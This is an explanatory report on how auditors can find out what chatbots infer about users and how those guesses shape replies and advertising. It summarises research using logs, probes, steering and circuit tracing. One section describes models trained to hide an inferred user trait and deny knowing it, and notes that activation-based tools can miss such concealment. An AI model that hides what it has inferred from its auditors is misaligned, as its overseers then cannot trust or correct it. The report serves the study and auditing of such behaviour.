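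It found personal health information in about 21 per cent of the conversations. In about 40 per cent of these, the information was only an age, gender or occupation that the user gave as background to a health question. Another 16 per cent described symptoms, and 8 per cent revealed stigmatised conditions such as HIV or drug use. The model classified 3.6 per cent of all conversations in the two highest risk levels, which include users naming their own hospital or doctor. The share was 5.5 per cent in Brazil and between 3.2 and 3.4 per cent in the other three countries.

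The model was instructed to assume that any symptom, drug or test result was the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. A father who asks what a rash and a fever mean, without mentioning that his daughter has them, would count as having disclosed his own illness. The auditors' own tool therefore makes the same mistake the chatbot made with Ruth. Two people checked 200 of the model's labels and accepted 94 per cent. But the model had already justified those labels, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at it independently.

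The study's headline figure for saved memories, that 41 per cent (2,899 of 7,051) contained health information, is inconsistent with its own risk scores. The model gave 5,760 of the memories a score of 1, which means no personal health data, and only 1,291 (18 per cent) a higher score. It therefore classed at least 1,608 memories as health information while also scoring them as having none. Many of these are probably among the 1,805 that gave only an age, a gender or an occupation, which isn't health information unless it comes with a health question.

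Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT records passing complaints as permanent traits. One example is a memory that the user has a persistent dry cough and a low fever in the evenings, which would be out of date within weeks. (They replaced identifying details in their examples with invented ones.) But judging by their totals, ChatGPT seems to have saved people's background more readily than their illnesses. Symptoms made up 16 per cent of the health information in conversations but only 4 per cent in memories, and stigmatised conditions made up 8 per cent in conversations and 5 per cent in memories. ChatGPT still saved 135 entries about stigmatised conditions, and 68 with direct identifiers such as medical record numbers.

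### Who donates, and who else is in the chats

Neither group of volunteers is representative of ChatGPT's users. Men made up 73 per cent of the participants in the European and American study and 66 per cent in the other study, which had only nine people aged 55 or over. Both studies excluded light users. Zaman and Hoque point out that their volunteers also had to know how to export their data. People planning something they want to hide, such as leaving a partner, are unlikely to upload their whole history to a crowd-working site, and those who do can delete the awkward chats first. But heavy users probably have more memories than average, so the bias could go in either direction.

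Donated records can prove that ChatGPT stored a certain kind of inference and show what it was based on. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. An auditor could get better evidence by choosing users at random and reporting how many refused to share their records, but only the operator has a list of users to choose from.

The chats also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. If Ruth donated her history, it would reveal that her sister is leaving London with her children. Replacing names and places with placeholders gives the sister some protection, but an auditor who reads "planning a move to [LOCATION]" can't check whether the system got the city right. Epoch AI's tool extracts the conversations in the user's browser and leaves out images, audio and billing records. A tool made for audits could take only the memories and the messages that triggered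 them, though even those would sometimes mention the sister.

### What the export leaves out

Both studies covered only the memories that ChatGPT saved during conversations, not the picture of each user that it builds in the background, which OpenAI has since made the basis of its memory system. Zaman and Hoque report that, to the best of their knowledge, ChatGPT's current export no longer contains memory entries. They also exported their own data from Claude and Gemini and found no equivalent field. Nobody can repeat either study on a new ChatGPT account from the export alone.

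Volunteers could copy out their memory summary instead, but it is incomplete. In another approach, Dash and colleagues gave open models examples of users' messages and the memories ChatGPT had made from them, then had the models predict the memories for other messages. Two of the researchers judged about 80 per cent of the predictions very similar to the real memories. An auditor who had only the conversations could use such a model to estimate what ChatGPT might have saved. However, the estimate would describe the old memory system and could not prove that ChatGPT had saved any particular memory.

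Conclusions about users that are held outside memory are even harder to obtain. OpenAI describes the rest of the export as "other relevant account data", but does not say whether that includes advertising topics, age scores or safety flags. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) mentions estimating users' ages and personalising advertisements, but does not list conclusions about users among the personal data that OpenAI collects.

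ChatGPT's settings show users some of the information it holds about them. According to OpenAI, the advertising controls show the topics that ChatGPT uses to choose advertisements, so volunteers could copy those by hand. But OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertising in the European Economic Area, where Article 15 of the GDPR applies, so the users with the clearest right to see an advertising profile were the least likely to have one. Age appears in the settings only as a category, and OpenAI's help pages don't describe any way for users to look up a safety flag.

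A formal request under Article 15 ought to produce more than the export does, but the known cases aren't encouraging. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who complained about OpenAI in 2023, writes that the company never gave him a comprehensible account of the data it held on him. At one point it blocked ChatGPT from generating information about him, which he had not asked for. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a man whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* alleges that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it processed, its sources or its recipients. In January 2025 Ireland's regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending late that year.

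Waiting for a regulator's decision takes too long to be part of an audit. In a case decided by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), a user asked OpenAI in June 2023 for the categories of data it held on them and a copy of everything it had used to train its models. The user complained to the Dutch authority that October, and it passed the case to Ireland the following April. The decision came about three years after the request.

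All of these requests predate ChatGPT's age prediction and advertising, which both began in early 2026, so they can't show how OpenAI would now answer a request for an age score or a safety flag. An auditor could find out with volunteers who already know that such a record exists, such as an adult whom the age classifier has moved to the teen version of ChatGPT, or a teenager whose parents received a safety alert. Each could send an Article 15 request that names the record. If the reply omitted the record without giving a reason, the auditor would know that the reply was incomplete.

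## What can auditors learn from logs, code and model internals?

With grey-box access, an auditor can read an operator's records directly instead of waiting for copies. Logs can show when the system noted that Ruth was moving, which messages led to the note, and what happened to it afterwards, while the source code shows what should have happened. With white-box access, the auditor can also look inside the language model for inferences about Ruth that could shape a reply without the system writing them down.

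### Checking a chatbot's claims against its records

Companion chatbots often claim to remember or understand their users. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) propose that auditors compare each claim with users' opinions of it, the log of everything the system wrote to memory, and the source code, then mark the claim supported, contradicted or unresolved.

They tried this on Lita, a companion chatbot they had built at Mamezo, a Japanese consultancy, and run for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita kept facts about each user, a model of each user's habits, and a first-person account of how Lita itself was changing. Each observation in the user model started with a confidence of 0.3, which should have risen by 0.1 when a later observation matched it and fallen by 0.15 when one contradicted it. This would be a sensible safeguard against mistakes like the one about Ruth,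 because a guess based on two questions would stay weak until something confirmed it.

According to the logs, the safeguard never worked. The system wrote 402 observations about users, and all of them still had a confidence of 0.3 at the end. The cause was in the code, which split each observation at the spaces and counted two as a match only if they shared at least three words. Lita's users wrote in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the code treated each observation as one long word and never found a match.

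The fault also affected which observations Lita deleted. When the store was full, the system should have deleted the observation with the lowest confidence, but all the confidence scores were equal, so it deleted the oldest. Only 106 of the 402 observations remained. Lita kept 12 of the 61 observations about the person who talked to it most, and 10 of the 15 about the person who talked to it least.

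Users could not have noticed most of this. Their ratings below are percentages of the scale, where 0 is the lowest possible answer and 100 the highest.

| Statement about Lita | Users' rating | What the records show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered past conversations | 67% | All 253 facts kept, 39 of them retrieved more than once | Supported |
| Understood the user's interests | 50% | 296 of 402 observations discarded, confidence never changed | The planned mechanism never ran; whether Lita understood users in some other way is unresolved |
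| Changed through its conversations | 1 of 9 users agreed | The step meant to consolidate changes never ran | The planned mechanism never ran; change by another route is unresolved |
| Is sensitive to sound | 72% | Lita used words about sound roughly five times as often as users did | Supported |
| Finds meaning in small things | 81% | Not audited | Unresolved |

Users could type a command to see what Lita had stored and inferred about them, but it listed only current entries, not those the system had discarded. Memory pages and data exports have the same limit. If a chatbot noted that Ruth was asking on her sister's behalf and later dropped the note, she would see only "planning a move to Leeds", while the log would contain both notes.

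Auditors can learn much more easily from logs whether a mechanism ran than whether it would have helped. Ikeda and Ishikawa replayed the 184 entries in Lita's account of itself, using a language model to decide which were redundant, and found that a working system might have merged about a quarter of them. Two people then applied the same criterion to a sample of 100 pairs, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.02). The share that should have been merged is therefore unknown, and an auditor would have the same trouble deciding whether two notes about a user express the same plan.

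The people who built Lita also audited it, so this was not a third-party audit. The questionnaire was anonymous, so they couldn't check whether the users whose records were most affected were the least satisfied. But the counts come from the complete logs, so the small number of users doesn't make them less reliable. Lita's builders found the fault only about four months after the trial, although the evidence was already in their logs. A commercial operator could easily have a similar fault without knowing it, and an outside auditor with the logs and code could find it. The auditor would have to check that the logs were complete, because a log contains only what an engineer decided to record.

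### How a probe works

A log won't show an inference that exists only in the language model's activations. To find one, auditors can train a probe, usually a linear classifier. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations at one layer of the model, θ₁ to θₙ are the weights, and p is the probability that the user belongs to a certain group, such as people over 64. LLaMa2Chat-13B, the model that Chen and colleagues studied, has 5,120 activations at each layer for each word or piece of a word. Training runs the model on conversations with users whose group is known and adjusts θ₁ to θₙ, but not the language model itself, until p is high for people in the group and low for everyone else.

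Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful classifier might itself work out the user's age from whatever information passes through the model. If a weighted sum is enough to recover the age, the model has put the information in a form that is easy to read, but it is harder to tell whether it did so because it was modelling the user.

The point at which the auditor takes the reading also matters. Chen and colleagues trained their reading probes after adding the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation. This invites the model to guess, so a high score could mean that the model can work out the user's age when prompted, not that it had already done so while answering. They trained a second set, the control probes, on the activations at the end of the user's own message, with nothing added. These were slightly less accurate.

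### The 2024 dashboard

Chen and colleagues used these probes in TalkTuner, a prototype that displayed the model's apparent estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the chat, each with a confidence percentage. Users could also change an estimate. If the system classified a man as female, he could pin "male", and the chatbot would answer his question again with its activations shifted accordingly.

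The dashboard is now dated, as LLaMa2Chat came out in 2023 and is far weaker than today's chatbots, but it is still useful to auditors because real people tried it. Nineteen participants asked the chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right about their age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average, well below the probes' scores on invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70 per cent of the time for men and 59 per cent for women. The participants were few and highly educated (nine had doctorates), so the size of this gap is uncertain, but Zaman and Garimella found a gap in the same direction.

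One male participant kept getting suggestions of dresses, and the dashboard displayed him as female. The probe behind the dashboard was wrong about him but seems to have been right about how the model was treating him. An auditor who checks a probe only against the facts about the user can therefore misjudge it, because a good probe should report the model's misreadings, and the auditor would count those as errors.

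The controls also showed users effects they would not otherwise have seen. The same participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set his socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot planned eight days. Some participants were uncomfortable seeing what the system had inferred, but most participants strongly wanted to see it (an average of 6.1 out of 7).

### What wording alone can predict

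The October 2026 critique of these probes, *How High Is 0.6?*, compared them with a classifier that counted single words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters in the same conversations. These are the shares of conversations that each method classified correctly, for all four traits:

| Trait | Wording only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
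| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The largest advantage of any probe over the wording classifier is two percentage points, for gender, or about ten of the 480 conversations that Chen and colleagues used to check the gender probe. Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the classifier, and every control probe scores below the classifier.

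One way to read such scores is to ask how much of the room left by the wording a probe manages to fill:

share of headroom = (probe's score − wording's score) ÷ (1 − wording's score)

For gender this is (0.94 − 0.92) ÷ (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, and for education it is negative. The wording leaves so little room for improvement that a few conversations could change either result, so *How High Is 0.6?* relies on the plain comparison.

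The wording classifier did so well because the language models that wrote the conversations, GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat, had instructions to make the user's age or gender show. When the classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's, its score fell to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender. *How High Is 0.6?* concludes that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's style of writing such users. That seems right for age and status, but a classifier trained on LLaMa2Chat's own conversations scored only 0.77 for gender, so those conversations may contain fewer clues to gender.

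The probes' scores don't show whether LLaMa2Chat has a user model. Any person or model judging a stranger's age from a chat has to rely on the wording, so the scores would be the same whether LLaMa2Chat inferred the user's age or its activations only encoded the wording.

Some probes pass this kind of test. One group of researchers trained probes to detect whether a statement is true, using only statements that compare numbers, and tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes scored 0.97, while a wording classifier did no better than chance. An auditor of user models could do the same by training a probe on one kind of conversation and testing it on another where the telltale words are different. *How High Is 0.6?* doesn't give scores for the user-trait probes on its harder test, so it doesn't show whether they would have held up better than a wording classifier. Kwon's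 probes for what users want from a reply have stronger support because they beat a wording classifier by more than 20 percentage points.

### Is steering better evidence?

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes its answer:

new activations = old activations + N × v

Here v is the direction, usually taken from a probe's weights, and N sets how strongly to push the model's activations along it. If the replies change as expected, the direction affects the model's behavior and doesn't just correlate with the user's words. A classifier of the user's wording can't be tested this way.

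Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each trait and had the model answer each one twice, steered towards opposite groups. GPT-4 then judged which answer was meant for which group. It was right 93 to 100 per cent of the time when the steering used the control probes' directions and 80 to 93 per cent when it used the reading probes' directions. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. The reading probes identified traits more accurately but changed the replies less effectively, so an auditor who picked a probe by its accuracy could end up monitoring a direction that the model uses less.

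Steering is better evidence than an accuracy score. It shows that a direction can change replies, but not how often the model's own guess about a user changes them. The researchers chose questions whose answers might well depend on the trait, and they steered the model at ten layers at once for every word of the answer, which can put it in a state it would never reach in an ordinary chat.

Holmov and colleagues shifted the internal states of three open models along directions representing 13 user attributes. Because any large disturbance might alter an answer, they also shifted the models in a random direction over the same range of strengths. This comparison strengthens their evidence that a model's judgement of a user's good faith affects whether it refuses.

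### Inferences from stereotypes

A better test would train the probe on different clues from those it is tested on. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, did this with three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained their probes only on introductions in which the user either stated an age, gender, race or socioeconomic status or mentioned none of these, so that the probes could also output "no information". The test conversations had six rounds of requests for advice, built from templates about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some mentioned neutral things such as bread, and others mentioned things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup.

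After conversations on stereotypically Asian topics such as miso soup, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral conversations. On Llama the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero. The introductions used to train the probes never linked miso soup to anyone, so the association between the food and the group probably comes from the language model.

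The models rarely revealed these guesses when asked direct questions such as "What is my race?", naming the stereotyped group in no more than 2 per cent of cases. But when a user whose conversation had included stereotypically Asian topics asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. An auditor who relied on asking direct questions through a test account would have concluded that the model had inferred nothing.

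When users stated one gender and then talked about interests associated with another, the probes indicated that Llama had inferred the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time. If the same happened with plans, Ruth could tell the chatbot at the start that she was asking for her sister, and the model might still treat her as the one moving after a few more questions about Leeds. The study covered only traits, so it did not test this possibility.

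Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to remove the guesses. Steering the model towards a user's group worked well when the user had stated it. When the user had not, they steered towards "no information", but answers to indirect questions then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. At high steering strengths, the answers broke down until they contained only the group's name. Operators who promise that a chatbot will make no assumptions about certain traits may therefore find it hard to keep that promise by adjusting activations, and an auditor should test the replies as well as the probe.

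In neutral conversations, where the right answer was always "no information", the probes on Llama and Gemma drifted towards classing users as children. The study doesn't explain why. An auditor who had run only the conversations about teenagers' hobbies might have mistaken this drift for an inference about age. The stereotypes were also largely American, and the template conversations were much more uniform than real chats.

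### Tracing the steps behind an answer

Suppose the chatbot mentions mortgages to Ruth. The model may have inferred that she is moving and mentioned mortgages for that reason, or it may have linked "schools" and "removal costs" directly to "mortgages" because the words often occur together. In the second case, there is no inference about Ruth to audit. A probe can't easily distinguish the two cases, but *circuit tracing*, which identifies the parts of a model that led to a particular answer, might.

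In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B down to individual neurons, the smallest units of the model's calculation. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by how much the answer would change if that activation changed slightly. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and tested them by turning them up or down.

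Their main example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Neither the question nor the answer, Austin, mentions Texas. The tracing found 257 neurons that mattered, and the researchers sorted 23 of them into groups by what they seemed to represent, including a group for Texas. When they suppressed that group, the model named the capital of a different state. This is good evidence that "Texas" was a step in reaching the answer. An auditor would want the same kind of evidence for "is moving house".

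The work also covers user modelling, which earlier circuit tracing had not. The researchers label each example by whether it has a given property, then look for neurons whose scores separate the two groups. The method therefore needs users whose details the auditor already knows, and, like probes, it is less reliable if the wording gives those details away. Auditors can guard against this by turning the neurons down and checking how the answer changes.

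Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Automatically generated descriptions of each neuron's function help, but they can mislead. One neuron almost perfectly picked out sums ending in 7, but its description was about the format of years in texts on American presidents. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "moving house" could miss the relevant neurons.

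### Models that conceal what they have inferred

A model may also deny knowing something that shapes its answers. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. The team trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to answer as if the user were a woman, or as if the user were a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and used various tools to guess which gender the model had been trained to assume.

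Tools that examined the model's activations improved the auditor's guesses, but methods that used only its inputs and outputs improved them more. The best of these led the auditor to the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time. This is probably because a model can refuse to answer a direct question without drawing on the fact it is concealing, so its activations at that moment may contain no trace of that fact. Failing to find an inference in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't made it, unless the auditor looks while the model is doing something that requires the inference.

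The most successful input and output methods need more control over the text that the model continues than an ordinary chat window gives, so an auditor with only a user account couldn't use them. The test was also artificial, which makes its results hard to transfer. The models learned one gender for all users during training instead of inferring it from a conversation. Cywiński and colleagues warn that knowledge acquired more naturally may be spread more widely through the model and be harder to find. In an earlier draft, training had left patterns in the activations of another test model that made the tools for examining model internals look unrealistically good, and they had to mix in unrelated conversations to remove those patterns.

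### What has been tried on commercial models

These studies all used open models, and none examined the internals of a commercial chatbot.

| Method | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and code | Qwen3-Next-80B, as part of Lita | None |
| Probes and steering | LLaMa2Chat-13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, two versions of OLMo, and the models in Kwon's study (probes only) | None |
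| Circuit tracing | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku, for tasks such as addition, not for inferences about users |
| Recovering concealed knowledge | Gemma 2 9B | None |

The entry for Claude comes from work by Anthropic researchers, which Arora and colleagues set out to reproduce on an open model. The Anthropic work shows that an operator can use such methods on its own products. Operators may well have run probes for user traits too, without publishing the results.

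Results from open models may not hold for a commercial model, because the open models themselves differed. After the same kind of conversation, the probe on Gemma detected the stereotyped group about four times as often as the probe on Llama. An auditor who wants to know what a particular chatbot infers has to examine that chatbot, and how much assurance the auditor can give depends on the access the operator allows.

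Logs and code would be the more practical place to start. An operator can open them to an auditor without handing over the weights, and the analysis of Lita took no special tools. An auditor could also use them to check some things more directly than by reading the activations, such as whether the system recorded that Ruth was moving and whether it deleted the note when she asked.

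## How can an audit show what the guesses are used for?

A log entry reading "planning a move to Leeds" proves that the system drew a conclusion about Ruth, but not that the conclusion changed any reply or advertisement. Some of the models in Kwon's study correctly identified that a person wanted recognition and gave them criticism anyway. To show that a system uses an inference, an auditor has to compare what the system did with what it would have done without the inference.

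Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, write this comparison as a formula. They define commercial influence as

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here P is the probability that the system recommends product x to a user with preferences u in situation c. The term do(π) means that someone has intervened, for instance by paying for a placement, and do(∅) means that nobody has. The same subtraction works if π is an inference instead of a payment. The "do" stands for setting π, which is different from just observing it. People whom a system labels "likely mover" will see more advertisements for removal firms than other people, but they also ask more questions about removals, and the questions alone might bring up the advertisements. The auditor therefore needs two sets of users who differ only in the label.

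### Two accounts that differ in one signal

An auditor without the operator's help can use test accounts to learn some of what the guesses are used for. For example, two accounts ask the same questions about schools in Leeds, and the second also asks about removal costs. Both then ask whether to accept a promotion in their present city. If the system mentions the drawbacks only to the second account, the question about removal costs is probably the reason.

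A difference between two answers may be due to chance, because a chatbot seldom gives the same answer twice. The auditor therefore also needs accounts that are identical in every respect, to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, ran the equivalent test on advertisements that AI agents receive from the outside tools they call, such as a shopping service that lists a paid product first. They sent 171 tools the same queries five times, 15 minutes apart, and measured the overlap between the advertisements in two responses (the number that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either). For repeated queries the overlap was 0.938, so the advertisements varied little by chance. It fell by 0.42 when the topic changed and by 0.40 when only the intent changed, in most cases from a bare topic to wanting to buy the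 thing online.

It is harder to change only one thing when the signal is a person's whole situation. In August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación and colleagues published an audit of ChatGPT's advertising that used 91 test accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive advertisements. The odds were multiplied by 0.98 for every additional $1,000 of median household income, which cuts them by almost two thirds over a difference of $50,000. But the accounts may also have had different conversations, so the result can't separate the effect of a low income from the effect of what the invented low-income users talked about. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, chose a narrower signal and varied the price of the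 device that the account used. That makes it much easier to change only one thing, but the price of a phone is only a rough guide to its owner's income.

Even with a perfect pair of accounts, the auditor varies what the user types, not what the system concludes from it. A reply about mortgages may therefore come from an association between topics rather than an inference that the user plans to move.

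### Switching the inference off

A *switch-off experiment* can show what effect an inference has. The operator takes the accounts for which its system has drawn a certain inference, picks half of them at random, and withholds the inference from any part of the system that would have used it. The messages, saved memories and model stay the same. Any difference between the halves, beyond what chance would produce, is the effect of the inference. Only the operator has access to the stored inference, so only the operator can run this experiment on real users or allow an auditor to run it. Companies routinely use the same kind of randomised comparison to decide whether to launch a feature.

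An auditor can run a crude version on test accounts through the settings. OpenAI lets people stop ChatGPT from using past chats and memory to choose advertisements, which makes it rely more on the current conversation. The auditor could turn this use off for half of a set of identical accounts. But the setting excludes everything from past chats at once, so the auditor can't isolate the effect of the guess "likely mover". The auditor would also be trusting a control that the audit should test.

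Researchers can do the whole audit on models they run themselves. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, gave 13 models fictional profiles of wealthy and low-income people and had them recommend flights and health insurance. Eight models recommended more expensive options to the wealthier people in every domain tested. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. The study also ran the models without any private information, as the switch-off condition. Compared with that baseline, private information raised the price of the flights recommended to wealthy users by $85 and lowered it by $51 for low-income users. An auditor who pooled two equal groups would have reported an average rise of $17 and missed that prices moved in opposite directions.

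Some of this may be good service, because a wealthy traveller might well prefer a better flight, but it is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest one. According to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*, when users made that request, the gap shrank to $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights that cost wealthy users $208 more. OpenAI responded that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

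The study also shows how switch-off experiments can mislead. When the researchers hid information about the person's job, GPT-5's gap on insurance grew by 40 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of $175 with access to only two emails, against $91 with the full inbox, and it opened financial emails first 97 per cent of the time. Removing one source of an inference may have no effect or make matters worse, because the model can reach the same conclusion from another source, such as the old chats behind a deleted memory. The experiment therefore has to block the conclusion at the point where the system uses it.

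### How many accounts are enough?

Suppose that 10 per cent of accounts see an advertisement for a removal firm when the inference is off, and 15 per cent do when it is on. The number of accounts needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, which means that the auditor accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. For 10 and 15 per cent, this gives 7.85 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 680 accounts per group. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

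| Rate with the inference off | Rate with it on | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 59 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 10% | 15% | 683 |
| 10% | 11% | about 14,750 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,750 |

These are numbers of accounts, not prompts, because answers from the same account are not independent. If the system has labelled an account a likely mover, for example, the label affects every answer that account receives. The usual correction divides the total number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per account and ρ measures how alike the answers from one account are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If an audit sends 200 prompts from each of 50 accounts and ρ is 0.2, the 10,000 prompts are equivalent to about 245 independent ones.

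Lurie and colleagues' 91 accounts held more than 127,000 conversations, which is plenty for describing what the advertisements look like. But if 10 per cent of one group of 45 accounts saw a certain advertisement, a comparison with a second group of 45 would reliably detect a higher rate only if about a third or more of the second group saw it. The researchers found no significant relationship between race and advertising, and cautioned that their sample was too small to draw definitive conclusions about it.

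An operator with hundreds of millions of users could easily fill two groups of 14,750, but an outsider who has to log in to each account by hand, as in *FORGETMENOT*, could not. Small effects on many people will therefore mostly go undetected unless operators run switch-off experiments or let others run them.

### Advertising by inferred intent

These tests are most urgent in advertising, because the operator there openly uses what it infers. OpenAI tells advertisers that it selects advertisements by "expected relevance and outcomes". An advertiser can describe the conversations in which its product would be relevant. The advertiser also sets the most it will pay and chooses whether OpenAI should aim for views, clicks or "conversions", meaning actions such as a purchase. OpenAI recommends a starting maximum of $3 to $5 per click.

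Based on OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026, Qiu and Mei describe the mechanism as a second-price auction weighted by relevance to the context and intent of the conversation. In a textbook auction of this kind, each advertiser's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose Ruth asks about removal costs. A removal firm bids $4 a click and the system rates its relevance at 0.6, while a home insurer bids $5 and is rated at 0.3. The scores are 2.4 and 1.5, so the removal firm wins and pays 1.5 ÷ 0.6, or $2.50. If the system were less sure that Ruth was moving and rated the firm's relevance at 0.4, the firm would still win but would pay $3.75.

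If OpenAI's auction works like this, the price of an advertisement already depends on an inferred intention, the kind of evidence Chaudhary and Penn's forecast lacked. Unexpectedly, the winner would pay less when the system is more confident. An auditor would need OpenAI's actual formula and some auction records to confirm this.

Some advertisements are targeted using contact details rather than conversations. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей* summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which bought advertisements in ChatGPT to see how the system worked. Advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches with accounts. A list needs more than 25,000 matches to be used for targeting, and shorter lists can only be used to exclude people. This sets a minimum size for targeted lists, which earlier assurances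 about "guardrails" did not. Test accounts with newly created email addresses won't be on any list, so an audit that relies on them will miss this kind of advertising.

Microsoft has published far more about how such a system infers what someone wants to buy. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model first decides whether a conversation is suitable for advertising. A second model then infers the user's commercial intent, writes search queries that express it, and picks three advertisements from the results. In the paper's example, a user asks for a beach holiday at Christmas with a direct flight from Heathrow, sees some suggestions, and then types "Anything not in the Caribbean". The model has to combine the new condition with the earlier ones. It also has to ignore attributes that only the assistant mentioned, such as luxury resorts, which is a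 sensible rule against one common source of false inferences.

During training, the first model loses two points for recommending an advertisement where human labellers wanted none, and one point for missing an opportunity to recommend one. The labellers' criteria are not obvious. They marked a request for a family camping resort with cabins and a kitchen as unsuitable for advertising because the person was looking for information, but a language model prompted to explain that label produced an argument that advertisements would be helpful.

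In an online test on real traffic, the new system increased revenue per thousand by 22 per cent and the coverage of advertisements by 74 per cent. This is strong evidence that the whole package raises revenue, but it doesn't show how much inferring intent contributed, because the test compared the new system with Microsoft's existing advertising system and not with the new system without the inference. If the thousand refers to turns of conversation, each advertisement earned about 30 per cent less than before, and the gain came from showing more of them.

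### Do advertisements influence the answers?

OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. It says that they run on separate systems from the chat model and that ChatGPT can't see an advertisement unless the user shares it. An auditor with grey-box access could check this directly by searching for advertisers' names, bids or instructions in the text the model receives before it answers.

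Without that access, the auditor can compare accounts. OpenAI lets free users turn off advertisements in return for fewer messages, so an auditor could randomly assign identical free accounts to have advertisements on or off, ask them all the same questions, and count how often the answers name a company currently advertising on the subject. The version without advertisements may also lack tools such as image generation and deep research, so the auditor would have to choose questions that don't need them.

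This comparison would miss an influence that affects every user. If OpenAI had trained the model to favour certain companies, accounts with and without advertisements would get the same slanted answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues that users without access to a model's training can't find out whether it has been tuned towards products. An auditor could still compare answers from before and after a company starts buying advertisements, using similar companies that never bought any as a control.

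The independent measurements so far are reassuring but indirect. Lurie and colleagues found the advertisements clearly separated from the text of the answers. SE Ranking, which sells a tool for tracking such advertisements, reports in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that the advertiser was among the answer's cited sources in 3.63 per cent of placements. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* gives the figure for Google's AI Mode as 11.53 per cent. These figures make crude favouritism towards advertisers unlikely, but they don't rule out a subtler kind, because nobody measured how often ChatGPT cites the same companies when they aren't advertising.

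SE Ranking's data set contained 50,006 commercial prompts, collected on one day in July 2026. SE Ranking usefully compared each advertisement with a shuffled set of prompts. About 14 per cent of the advertisements were no closer to their own prompt than to a random one, so matching to intent fails fairly often.

The same data don't show whether OpenAI keeps advertisements away from sensitive conversations. Advertisements appeared on 28.69 per cent of the healthcare prompts, but Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* notes that these were commercial questions the company had sorted under healthcare. OpenAI also relaxed its rules in April 2026, so advertisements are no longer barred by default from medical, legal and financial advice, though its original announcement still carried the stricter wording. To test whether sensitive conversations are protected,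 an audit would have to send the chatbot messages that are clearly about someone's own illness.

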